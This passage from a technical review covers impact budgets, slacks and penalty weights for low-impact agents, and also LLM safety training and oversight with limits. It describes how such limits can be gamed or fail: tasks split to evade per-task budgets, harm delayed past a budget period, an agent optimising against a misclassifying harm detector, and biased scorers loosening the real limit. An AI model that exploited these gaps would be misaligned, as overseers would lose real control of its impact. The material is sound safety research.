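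The designer then has to decide what the agent should do. It could stop and report the conflict, as Zhang and colleagues propose, or ask for a larger budget. It could also choose the plan that exceeds the budget least, which here is Corner, with four times the permitted impact. That last rule always produces a plan, but the budget is no longer a strict limit, because the agent will exceed it whenever the task can't be done within it.

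Stopping is safe only if the agent has not begun something that is dangerous to abandon. Amodei and colleagues point out that suddenly stopping is hardly passive for an agent carrying a heavy box. The agent should check before it starts whether any policy stays within the budget, and it may need to reserve some of the budget for putting the box down.

### Side effects that depend on the whole run

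Some side effects depend on a sequence of actions, so a fixed penalty for each action can't represent them. A pedestrian may not mind being splashed once by a passing car but object to being splashed all the time. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, by Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, sorts each complete run into a category, such as no side effect, mild or severe. It then limits how often each category may occur and also sets a slack on the task.

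To plan with such categories, the robot needs a memory of what it has done. Srivastava and colleagues give it a finite state controller, a small machine that moves between a few internal nodes as events occur and assigns the run a category when it ends. The controller learns its rules from labelled examples of past runs. The planner then treats each pair of robot state and controller node as a single state, so ordinary linear programming applies again.

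In the box-pushing problem, the side effect is mild if the robot dirties up to a quarter of the rug and severe if it dirties more. A controller with eight nodes, trained on 75 runs, predicted the right category for about 91% of new runs. A robot that ignored side effects caused severe ones in about 95% of runs. With a limit of zero on both categories and a slack of 20% or 25%, a robot using the new method caused none in 10,000 simulated runs. With a slack of 15%, the method found no solution. In a driving problem, the original policy always caused a severe side effect, but the method's policies caused none at any of the three slacks.

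The older LMDP method barely reduced side effects in either problem. The new method uses both a budget and slack, so this result isn't evidence that budgets work better than slacks. The LMDP can't represent side effects that depend on a whole run, and its limit on each step was far too tight. In a simpler test, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, for a one-off loss of 5, which was exactly its slack. With γ at 0.99, the LMDP allowed a loss of only 0.05 at each step, so it ruled out the wrapping.

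The formula has a weakness when the limit is above zero, because it gives later side effects less weight and the controller reports a category only at the end of a run. With γ at 0.99, a side effect reported after 100 steps counts for about 0.37, so a limit of 0.1 would permit side effects in about 27% of runs of that length and in a larger share of longer runs. At a limit of zero, discounting makes no difference.

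Low and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the undiscounted share of runs in each category, which makes the limit a chance constraint. For example, a limit of 0.05 on severe side effects allows them in at most 5% of runs. A neural network estimates the probability that a run belongs to each category, and the agent learns its policy using a Lagrange multiplier.

The designer no longer has to invent a numerical penalty for each kind of harm, since people only label runs as mild or severe. But the limit applies to the network's estimates, not to the actual share of severe runs. If the network detected only half of all severe runs and raised no false alarms, a 5% limit would allow 10% of runs to be severe. An agent that optimises against the network may also find runs that the network misclassifies.

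### What counts towards the total

A budget of 8 can be strict or lax depending on how the designer adds up impact. With discounting, damage counts for less the longer the agent waits to cause it. Suppose the robot must commit to one plan and can only drive straight over the rug or do nothing. With γ at 0.95, it can stay within the budget by waiting five steps and then driving over the rug, which gets just as dirty as it would have without the wait. The discounted impact is 7.7 and the task value is 77.

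The designer could discount the reward but not the impact, but then the linear program would no longer work as written, because it uses the same discounted counts x(s, a) for both totals. Without discounting, an agent that never stops working will also eventually use up any fixed budget. If its wheels wear the floor by 0.01 units a day, a budget of 2 lasts 200 days.

The baseline determines whether a lasting effect counts once or at every step. Suppose a broken vase counts as one unit. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the vase counts again at every later step, and the discounted total approaches 20 when γ is 0.95. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the vase counts only when it breaks. A budget of 5 would therefore forbid breaking even one vase at the outset under the first baseline but allow breaking five under the second.

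If the robot moves a chair out of its way and then puts it back, adding up the changes gives two units of impact, while comparing only the final position with the original gives zero. Adding up the changes prevents the agent from offsetting damage by undoing something else later. But it also discourages the agent from tidying up, because putting the chair back uses more of the budget.

The total impact also depends on the length of a step. If an agent's prospects on some goal rise by 3 and then fall by 2, the total is 5 when each change is a separate step and 1 when both happen within one step. In Turner's measure, dividing the same behaviour into shorter steps can raise the total but never lower it.

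Amodei and colleagues suggest measuring change from a policy the designer already knows to be safe, instead of from inaction. If that policy were to take the detour, the robot could take it with a budget of zero, because the budget would limit only departures from the policy. They also warn that a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing, depending on how the world is described. If it counts as constantly changing, a robot that switches on a fan may use up its budget just by leaving it on.

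A budget also needs a rule for when it resets. If each delivery has a budget of 2, 500 deliveries may have a total impact of 1,000. Someone could also get around a per-task budget by dividing a job with an impact of 10 into five errands with an impact of 2 each. The designer could instead set one budget for the whole year, but the robot might then use it up by autumn and have to stop working.

The same problem arises within a task if the agent replans without a record of how much of the budget it has used. Suppose pressing a button uses a tenth of the budget and works half the time. No single plan can include more than ten presses, but if the button keeps failing and every new plan starts with a full budget, the agent may keep pressing it indefinitely. Turner's version counts past impact against each new plan's budget until the end of a fixed period, so the agent has a reason to delay harmful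 effects until the period is over.

If several agents work in the same place, their separate budgets add up, so ten robots with a budget of 2 each can have a total impact of up to 20. Dividing one total budget equally can leave part of it unused. If three robots split a budget of 6, each gets 2, and a robot whose only route has an impact of 3 can't work even if the others stay idle. A shared budget avoids this problem but encourages each robot to use it up before the others do. Adding up each robot's own impact also misses harm that arises only in combination, such as the noise from two robots pushing at once.

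Finally, a budget alone gives the agent no reason to keep its impact below the limit. With b = 10, the robot would choose a plan worth 100.01 points with an impact of 10 over one worth 100 with no impact. The designer can tell the agent to break ties in task value by choosing the plan with less impact, but that doesn't help when the higher-impact plan is even slightly better at the task. Adding a small penalty weight does help. With b = 10 and λ = 2, the detour scores 81, the straight route 80 and the corner 78, so the robot takes the detour. The weight alone would let it wreck the room, which would score 800, but the budget rules that plan out.

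## When a weight, a slack and a budget select the same policy

With a slack, the agent minimises impact subject to a limit on task value, while with an impact budget it maximises task value subject to a limit on impact. The same policy can solve both problems. For example, a robot that has to commit to a single plan cuts the corner of the rug with either a slack of 6 or a budget of 8.

For every Pareto-optimal policy π, a budget of D(π) and a slack of V\* − V(π) each select π.

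The slack and the budget also match when the robot may choose at random. With a slack of 6, it goes straight 60% of the time and takes the detour otherwise, for an average task value of 94 and an average impact of 6.8. A budget of 6.8 produces the same mixture. In mixtures of the two routes, each unit of impact avoided lowers the average task value by 1.875 points, so a budget of b matches a slack of 1.875 × (10 − b).

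### From a weight to a limit

A plan with the highest V − λD for some positive penalty weight λ is Pareto-optimal. A budget equal to the plan's impact therefore selects it too, and so does a slack equal to its loss of task value.

The converse is false, because a budget of 8 selects the corner plan, which no weight selects. As the designer raises the budget, the robot moves from doing nothing to the detour, then the corner, then the straight route. Lowering the weight produces the same sequence without the corner.

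Lindner and colleagues suggest that a designer can use λ to communicate constraints to the agent. In the rug example, a designer could communicate only three budgets with λ. Weights above 42.5 correspond to a budget of 0, weights between 1.875 and 42.5 to a budget of 2, and weights below 1.875 to a budget of 10.

### From a limit to a weight

The converse does hold, with one qualification, if the agent may choose at random. The argument uses the Lagrangian, which adds the budget to the weighted score:

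L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(D(π) − b).

For a given λ and b, the term λb is the same for every policy, so maximising L is the same as maximising V − λD. A policy within the budget has D(π) ≤ b, so its L is at least as large as its task value. The highest L at any weight is therefore an upper bound on what the agent can earn within the budget. For a budget of 8, the bounds are:

| Weight λ | Highest V − λD | Bound after adding 8λ |
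|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 98 |
| 1.875 | 81.25 | 96.25 |
| 3 | 79 | 103 |
| 10 | 65 | 145 |

The lowest bound is 96.25, which is also what the robot earns with the best mixture for this budget. The weight that gives this bound, 1.875, is the Lagrange multiplier. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable value, and here it is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that for any budget there is a penalty weight at which the best policy within the budget also maximises task value minus weighted impact. The theorem assumes that the agent may randomise, that rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The proof relies on the fact that the graph of best task value against budget never bends upwards. To see why, take the best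 policies for two budgets and average how often they take each action in each state. Some policy has exactly those averaged frequencies, and its task value and impact are halfway between theirs. The best value at the halfway budget is therefore at least halfway between the two best values. Because the graph never bends upwards, a straight line can touch it from above at the chosen budget, and the slope of that line is the weight.

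In the rug example, task value rises by 42.5 points per unit of budget up to 2 units, then by 1.875 per unit up to 10, and is flat after that. The multiplier on the budget limit is this slope, the task value that one more unit of budget would add. The multiplier in the slack problem is the impact that one more point of slack would remove. Between 2 and 10 units of impact, it is 1/1.875, or about 0.53 units per point.

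When the budget is zero, no policy can have an impact strictly below it, because impact can't be negative. In a finite CMDP, the problem is still a linear program, so by linear programming duality a multiplier exists whenever an optimal solution does. In the rug example, any weight of at least 42.5 is such a multiplier.

Paternain and colleagues note that weights and limits trace the same Pareto front but that the relationship between them is not simple. Raising the budget from 3 to 9 makes the robot go straight in 87.5% of runs instead of 12.5%, yet the multiplier stays at 1.875. At a budget of exactly 2, every weight from 1.875 to 42.5 is a multiplier.

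The theorem also holds approximately when a neural network represents the policy. The error depends on how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy, and it may grow with the horizon. If the network's action probabilities in each state differ from the target policy's by a total of at most ε, the error in visiting frequencies is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

### A tie that the weight cannot break

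Even the right multiplier may not determine the policy. At λ = 1.875, the straight route over the rug, the detour and every mixture of the two have the same score of 81.25. These mixtures include the 60% mixture for a slack of 6 and the 75% mixture for a budget of 8. A standard planner that receives only the penalised reward would probably return either the straight route, which exceeds the budget of 8, or the detour, which leaves most of it unused.

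*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every policy ties. An agent patrols a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. It can do this by tossing a coin at each step to choose between its two available actions, which makes it spend a third of its time in each place.

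No fixed weights make that policy the only optimal one. Suppose a step at the base is worth 1 and a step in either region is worth w. If w is below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the two regions. If w is above 1, it enters one region and never leaves. If w is 1, all steps are worth the same, so all policies score the same. Unequal weights for the regions don't help, because the agent then prefers one of them.

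One remedy is to keep adjusting the weight while the agent works. For an impact budget, the update after each run is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(D − b)),

where D is the impact of that run and η is a small step size. The weight rises after a run that exceeds the budget and falls after one that stays below it. In the rug example with a budget of 8 and η at 0.01, suppose that λ starts at 1.83. The robot goes straight three times, and each run adds 0.02, which brings λ to 1.89. That is above 1.875, so the robot takes the detour, which subtracts 0.06 and returns λ to 1.83. The robot therefore goes straight in three runs out of four, and its average impact is 8.

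Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that such a process meets the constraints in the long run with probability one, provided that some policy stays strictly within the limits and the estimates of each policy's average rewards are accurate. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible difference between a single reading and its limit. In the rug example B is 8, so the shortfall is at most 0.32 points. But the designer can't stop the updates and keep the current policy, because the robot would always take the detour if λ stopped at 1.89 and always drive over the rug if it stopped at 1.87. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore make λ part of the agent's state. The agent learns during training what to do at every value of λ, and in use it keeps updating λ and acts on the current value.

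### Where the match fails

Without randomisation, a duality gap can appear. If the robot must commit to one plan, the most it can earn with a budget of 8 is 94, from the corner plan, but the lowest upper bound from any weight is 96.25. The gap of 2.25 points is how far the corner plan falls short of the mixture. The usual proof that the gap is zero fails because averaging the visiting frequencies of two deterministic policies may give frequencies that no deterministic policy has.

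The gap can close again in continuous spaces. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that it is zero for deterministic policies under a non-atomicity assumption, which roughly means that no single state has a positive probability. Intuitively, the policy can then vary its action with the state instead of tossing a coin. If the box starts at a slightly different point each time, the robot can go straight from three quarters of the starting points and take the detour from the rest.

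A cap on every run can also select a different policy from a weight on impact, because the weight penalizes average impact. A per-run cap of 8 requires the corner plan, which no weight on impact selects. A large enough weight on exceeding the cap would select it. If the designer deducts more than 6 points from any run whose impact exceeds 8, the straight route scores less than 94 and the corner plan wins. The agent then has to track its impact during the run, as it does under the cap.

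The match can also end when the environment changes. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the right weights depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. Suppose the designer has found that a weight of 1.875, a slack of 6 and a budget of 6.8 all allow the same mixture in the rug example, and then somebody moves the furniture, which makes the detour slower or faster:

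| Rule | Detour worth 85 | Detour worth 80 | Detour worth 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.875 | Any mixture of Straight and Detour | Straight: V = 100, D = 10 | Detour: V = 94, D = 2 |
| δ = 6 | 60% Straight: V = 94, D = 6.8 | 70% Straight: V = 94, D = 7.6 | Detour: V = 94, D = 2 |
| b = 6.8 | 60% Straight: V = 94, D = 6.8 | 60% Straight: V = 92, D = 6.8 | 60% Straight: V = 97.6, D = 6.8 |

The slack holds task value at 94 and lets impact vary, while the budget holds impact fixed and lets task value vary. Under the weight, both can vary, and a five-point change in the value of the detour is enough to make the robot drive over the rug on every run.

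### Strict priority and very small weights

A slack of zero, which gives the task strict priority, also has a matching weight in any one finite MDP with discounting. Such an MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Let g be the difference between V\* and the next-best task value among these policies, and let M be the largest difference in impact between any two of them. If λ is positive but below g/M, the penalty changes the comparison between any two policies by less than g. It therefore can't outweigh a loss of task value from V\*, but it still breaks exact ties. In the rug example, g is 6 and M is 10, so any positive weight below 0.6 is guaranteed to work, though the actual limit is 1.875.

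That weight may not reproduce the strict order in another environment. If the detour is worth 99.99 and λ is 0.5, the detour scores 98.99 and the straight route 95. The weighted agent takes the detour, while an agent with strict priorities drives over the rug to gain another 0.01 points. Most rug owners would prefer the detour. However small the designer makes λ, some environment has a task gain too small to justify one more unit of impact at that weight.

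A cleverer formula for combining the two rewards would not solve this. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains why in terms of expected utility theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a single number so that the preferred gamble is the one with the highest expected number. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q.

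Strict priorities violate this axiom. Let p be a delivery worth 100 points with an impact of 2, let q be the same delivery with an impact of 10, and let r be no delivery. An agent that puts the task first prefers p to q and q to r. Suppose a gamble gives p with probability α and r otherwise. If α is below 1, the gamble's expected task value is below 100, so the agent prefers q. If α is 1, the gamble is the same as p, so the agent prefers the gamble. No value of α makes the agent indifferent between the gamble and q, so no single number for each outcome can represent its preferences.

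In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, an agent's preferences can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers and comparing their expected values in order of priority. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of events, for agents whose preferences about the future don't depend on the past. They also identify a simple case that needs only two numbers, in which one outcome is so bad that any gamble that risks it is worse than any gamble that doesn't. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding that outcome and then, if there is a tie, the expected utility of the other outcomes. Here safety has priority instead of the task, but the preferences violate continuity in the same way.

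A large finite penalty can imitate this order as long as the risks are not too small. Suppose a safe plan is worth 85, a risky one is worth 100 if all goes well, and a disaster counts as −1,000,000. The agent takes the risky plan when the chance of disaster is below about 1.5 in 100,000. It therefore behaves as if safety had strict priority in a building where every risk is at least 1 in 10,000, but takes the risky plan where the risk is 1 in a million. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. They also accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

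CMDPs violate a second axiom, independence, under which mixing two options with the same third option should not reverse the agent's preference between them. With a budget of 8, the robot must prefer the detour to the straight route, because the straight route has an impact of 10. If a coin toss decides whether the robot stays still instead, the straight route has an average impact of 5 and an average task value of 50, while the detour has an average task value of 42.5. Both options are now within the budget, so the robot prefers the straight route.

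Under a strict order and some conditions on discounting, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that one deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. In a CMDP, the best policy may have to be randomised and may depend on where the agent starts. For example, if half the runs begin in another room where the best plan has an impact of 2, the robot can drive over the rug in all the other runs and still have an average impact of 6. If every run begins in the room with the rug, it can drive over the rug only 75% of the time.

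### A limit on harmful answers during training

Two studies from 2026 set a limit and adjusted the penalty weight during training to meet it. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model with 2 billion parameters that answers questions about text and images. It measured harmful answers rather than impact on an environment, but the mathematics is that of a CMDP. It used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. An automatic scorer estimated the probability that each answer gave harmful help or refused a legitimate request. Each kind of failure had its own limit and its own weight, called a multiplier, which rose when the average score exceeded the limit and fell otherwise.

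A separate language model then judged answers to about 1,000 adversarial prompts that Han had kept out of training. One random seed gave these results, with a limit of 10% on refusals wherever the multipliers followed limits:

| Setting for harm | Weight at the end | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 12.2% |
| Limit of 20% | 0 | 12.0% |
| Limit of 10% | 1.42 | 7.6% |
| Limit of 5% | 3.78 | 6.5% |
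| Fixed weight | 1.42 | 12.0% |
| Fixed weight | 2 | 8.1% |

Tighter limits led to fewer harmful answers. The model already met the 20% limit, so the multiplier returned to zero and the limit had no effect. With the 5% limit, the multiplier was still rising when training stopped after 80 steps, and the model had not yet met the limit.

The runs with fixed weights show how hard it is to turn a limit into a weight. Under the 10% limit, the multiplier rose to 2.0 and then settled at 1.42. A run with the weight fixed at 1.42 had almost as many harmful answers as a run with no limit, while a run with the weight fixed at 2 came close to the result of the limit. Han concludes that the weight that works can be found only from the path of the multiplier. Single runs are weak evidence for this, because the 10% limit reduced harmful answers by 0.2, 4.6 and 5.7 percentage points in three runs with different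 seeds.

The effect of a fixed weight also depended on the scorer. With a different scorer, based on an open model with 4 billion parameters, the same weight of 2 gave 9.7% harmful answers instead of 8.1%.

The training method can also cancel the weight. In Han's setup, an answer to a harmful prompt has a reward of 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability of harm. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If a group has two answers, with p at 0.2 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when λ is 0, and 0 and −2 when λ is 4, but after standardisation they are +1 and −1 in both cases. The multiplier λ can therefore rise without changing what the model learns. When Han ran the limit this way, harmful answers averaged 10.2% over three seeds, compared with 8.9% with no limit.

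### A biased meter

A limit applies to what the meter reads, which may not be the true amount. Let D be the true average, let the reading be D + e, and let b be the limit. Han proves that the multiplier can come to rest in only three ways:

- Between zero and its maximum, the multiplier stays still only if the reading equals the limit. Then D + e = b, so the true average is b − e.
- At zero, the reading is no higher than the limit, so the true average is at most b − e.
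- At its maximum, the reading is no lower than the limit, so the true average is at least b − e.

The designer therefore enforces b − e instead of b. If the robot's sensor overstates every impact by 1 unit, a budget of 8 works like a budget of 7, and the robot goes straight in 62.5% of runs instead of 75%. If the sensor understates every impact by 3, the straight route's measured impact is 7, so the weight falls to zero and the robot always goes straight over the rug. If the sensor overstates every impact by 9, even the measured impact of doing nothing exceeds the budget, and the weight climbs to its maximum.

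The open scorer had this last fault. It estimated the average probability of refusal at 18%, while judges found refusals in only 2% of answers. Because this 16-point bias exceeded the 10% limit, no model could satisfy the constraint, so the penalty on refusals kept growing and worked against the limit on harm. Over three seeds, harmful answers averaged 11.9%, compared with 13.1% without limits. Han then used labelled answers to correct the average level of the scores in the penalty and the constraint, and harmful answers fell to 6.1%. The labels came from the same model that judged the final results, but correcting with another model's labels gave 6.6%.

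A scorer can rank answers well and still give scores that are too high or too low. Han changed the size of the scores while preserving their order. Raising each probability to the power of 0.3 makes it larger, and both multipliers then climbed to their maximum of 10 in all three seeds. Cubing each probability makes it smaller, and the multipliers then fell to zero and left harmful answers at 12.2%. An impact budget therefore needs more than a measure that ranks plans correctly, because the size of the measured values determines how strict the budget is.

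### A limit on violations during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, that adjusts the weight after each action of an agent already in use. Several overseers, which may be weaker models, score every available action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest utility minus λ times the penalty. The controller then observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates

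λ ← λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the target for the average loss. With both η and α at 0.1, a harmless action lowers λ by 0.01 and a full violation raises it by 0.09, so λ stays level when one action in ten is a violation.

The proof of the guarantee is short. After T steps, λ has changed by η times the total loss minus ηαT. Rearranging gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(ηT).

The weight can't grow without limit. At some value λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the agent always takes the baseline action, whose loss is zero by assumption. From then on λ can only fall or stay level, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η. The average loss is therefore at most

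α + ((λ̄ − initial λ)/η + 1)/T.

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. It requires a finite number of states and actions, a harmless baseline action in every state, and a positive penalty for every other action. If λ starts at 0 and λ̄ is 1, a target of 10% guarantees an average loss of at most 21% after 100 steps and about 10.1% after 10,000.

The guarantee covers only the loss. The weight λ applies to differences between the overseers' scores, while the limit applies to violations, so λ is not the Lagrange multiplier of a CMDP. Nothing shows that the agent earns the most reward it could within the limit. As written, the update also lets λ fall below zero after a long run of harmless actions, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. A floor at zero, like the one in Han's update, prevents this without weakening the bound.

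The researchers tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for ethical violations such as deception, theft and physical harm. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

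| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates were close to their targets, though they slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games. The researchers attribute the excess in the first game to the short runs, for which the extra term in the bound is still large. A 15% target did not reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second.

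Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the violations, so the limit applied only to violations the model detected. Random errors that average zero cancel out over time, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. A persistent error of up to σ can raise the true average loss above the target by as much as σ, which agrees with Han's result for a biased scorer.

A smaller experiment compared the adjustable weight with a fixed AUP weight as conditions changed. An agent crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In the summer example, the agent harmed 61 animals with the adjustable weight and 88 with the fixed one. In the winter example, the fixed weight made the agent wait for up to 33 steps at a time, and it harmed 19 animals. With the adjustable weight, it explored more and harmed 55. Across the two examples, the adjustable weight led to slightly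 more harm, 116 animals against 107. The limit applied to the share of steps that harmed any animal, so when animals were scarce, the controller lowered the weight and the agent harmed animals on as many steps as the limit allowed.

The method is unsuitable for rare catastrophes, as the researchers acknowledge. The weight rises only after a loss has occurred, and a single disaster in 10,000 steps barely changes the average.

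## Thresholds and priorities in reinforcement learning agents

Most of the methods described so far plan with a known model. A reinforcement learning agent instead must estimate from experience the task reward and impact that will follow each action, and it ranks actions by those estimates. Researchers often build a limit into this ranking with thresholded lexicographic ordering. The designer sets a threshold on the first objective. The agent treats all values at or above that threshold as equal and uses the next objective to choose between the actions that reach it.

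### Where to put the threshold

Suppose that option u has values u₁ and u₂ on the two objectives, that higher values are better, and that the threshold is τ. Option u ranks above option v if

min(u₁, τ) > min(v₁, τ), or if these are equal and u₂ > v₂.

For impact, the value is −D, so that less impact counts as better. The designer can put the threshold on the task, on impact or on both. In the rug example:

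- If the task comes first with a threshold of 90 points, Straight and Corner both count as 90. Corner has less impact, so the robot cuts the corner.
- If impact comes first with a threshold of 8, Corner, Detour and Nothing tie. Corner has the highest task value, so the robot again cuts the corner, as it would with an impact budget of 8.
- If the thresholds are an impact of 8 and a task value of 80, Corner and Detour pass both. The agent then compares the full values in order of priority, and if impact comes first, it takes the detour.

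If no plan reaches the first threshold, the agent gets as close to it as it can, so the rule always selects something.

A threshold on the task resembles a slack, but the designer states it as an absolute figure. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, by Tercan and Prabhu, gives the example of a traveller who has to arrive within 30 minutes, however fast the fastest route is. A threshold of 85 points and a slack of 15 both select the detour in the original rug example, but they respond differently to changes:

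| Situation | Threshold of 85 | Slack of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans | Detour | Detour |
| A new plan earns 1,000 points with an impact of 100 | Detour | The new plan |
| All three routes are worth 20 points less | Straight | Detour |

In the second case, the 915 points above the threshold don't affect the agent's choice. In the third case, no plan reaches 85 points, so the agent pursues task reward alone and drives over the rug.

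### Reward already earned

Thresholds cause a difficulty for learning agents that penalty weights do not. Suppose a robot must earn at least 10 points in every run and, subject to that, minimise its impact. Its first step earns either 4 or 8 points, with equal probability, and leads to the same state either way. It can then take a short route, which earns 6 points and has an impact of 5, or a clean route, which earns 2 points and has no impact.

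| Earned so far | Total by the short route | Total by the clean route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 10 | Clean |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | Short |

A robot that remembers what it has earned reaches 10 points in every run, with an average impact of 2.5. A robot that looks only at its current state can't tell the two cases apart. Always taking the short route gives it an impact of 5 in every run, and always taking the clean one makes it miss the threshold half the time.

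Ordinary Q-learning uses only the current state. It estimates the reward still to come, which is 6 points for the short route and 2 for the clean one. Both are below the threshold of 10, so clipping changes neither, and the agent always takes the short route. It would do this even if the first step always earned 8 points, enough for the clean route to reach the threshold, because it compares a threshold for the whole run with the reward from only part of it.

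Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value from the immediate reward and the value of the best continuation. That works when the best continuation from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but here it depends on whether the agent arrived with 4 points or 8.

The usual remedy is to augment the environment's state with the reward earned so far, so that the agent can add this reward to its estimates before clipping them. If the agent has already earned 8 points, the totals are 14 for the short route and 10 for the clean one. Both are clipped to 10, so the agent chooses the clean route for its lower impact. If it has earned 4 points, the totals are 10 and 6, so it chooses the short route.

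Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a similar example in which an agent's score is the lower of its totals on two objectives. The agent scores 4 in every run with an augmented state and averages 2 without one. They also note that the best policy does not need the augmented state in some cases, such as deterministic environments and tasks that give rewards only at the end. Even then, a Q-learning agent may need it to choose its actions, as in the example of the robot that always earns 8 points.

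If the threshold applies only to the average over many runs, a randomised policy can meet it without the record. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the two routes, it averages exactly 10 points with an average impact of 2.5.

### An impact measure based on potentials

A threshold on impact also requires the agent to keep a record, as a per-run cap does. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, propose a measure that makes this easier. It assigns each state a potential, Φ(s), which falls as the state departs further from how things were at the start. The impact reward for a step is the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, the changes over a run add up to

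(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, so the impact so far depends only on the starting state and the current one, and the agent doesn't need a separate record of it. Vamplew and colleagues mention a simpler state space as one advantage of the measure. Another is that nobody has to specify a separate safety reward for each task.

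If the robot opens a door and then closes it, the two changes cancel. The measure therefore misses harm done in the meantime, such as a cat escaping through the open door. It also has the usual drawback of a starting-state baseline, as with the sushi on the conveyor belt.

Vamplew and colleagues tested several rules for choosing actions, all based on lexicographic ordering, against an ordinary Q-learning agent with only the task reward. Like Krakovna and colleagues, they scored the agents with a hidden function that represented the behaviour they actually wanted. The four test environments were small grids with a penalty of 1 point per time step:

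- **Breakable Bottles:** The agent delivers two bottles for 25 points each. If it carries both at once, it may drop one on the way, with a probability of 10% on a tile. A dropped bottle breaks, and the hidden score deducts 50 points for each bottle left on the floor.
- **Unbreakable Bottles:** The task is the same, but the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- **Doors:** The agent can reach the goal by a corridor in 10 moves or through doors in 6. Closing the doors behind it makes the second route 8 moves long. The hidden score deducts 10 points for a door left open.
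- **Sokoban:** A box blocks the way to the goal. The quick solution pushes it into a corner for good, while a slower one pushes it aside. The hidden score deducts 25 points for each wall that the box finally touches.

In Doors, the potential-based measure gives the desired result. Total impact is zero whether the agent takes the corridor or goes through the doors and closes them behind it, so an agent that puts minimizing impact first takes the faster route, through the doors. If impact accumulated for every step with a door open, the agent would take the corridor.

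The thresholded agents could find policies that balanced the two objectives, but sometimes they stopped doing anything useful during learning.

### A smooth alternative

To avoid this problem, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, replaced the threshold with a smooth function. They called it SFELLA, short for split-function exp-log loss aversion. It transforms each objective's value x separately and adds up the results:

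f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise.

Each additional unit of gain therefore adds less to the total, while each additional unit of loss subtracts more. A gain of 10 contributes 2.4, and a loss of 10 contributes about −22,000. Every change in either objective affects the total, whereas a thresholded agent ignores improvements beyond the threshold.

Smith and colleagues compared this function with a threshold on impact and with an equally weighted sum, which is a penalty weight of 1. Each agent learned for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100 without learning, and they repeated this 100 times. In another test, they multiplied the impact reward by 100, which turns the equally weighted sum into a penalty weight of 100. The table gives the average hidden score during learning and after it:

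| Environment | Threshold on impact | SFELLA | Weight of 1 | Weight of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 1.8, then 36.0 | 6.5, then 36.0 | 1.5, then 27.4 | 6.1, then 36.0 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.1, then 43.6 | 28.0, then 43.6 | 28.8, then 43.7 | 27.4, then 43.6 |
| Doors | 3.9, then 43.0 | 4.4, then 43.0 | −0.5, then 25.0 | 4.0, then 43.0 |
| Sokoban | 10.8, then 40.0 | −10.3, then 4.4 | −15.0, then −4.0 | 10.9, then 40.0 |

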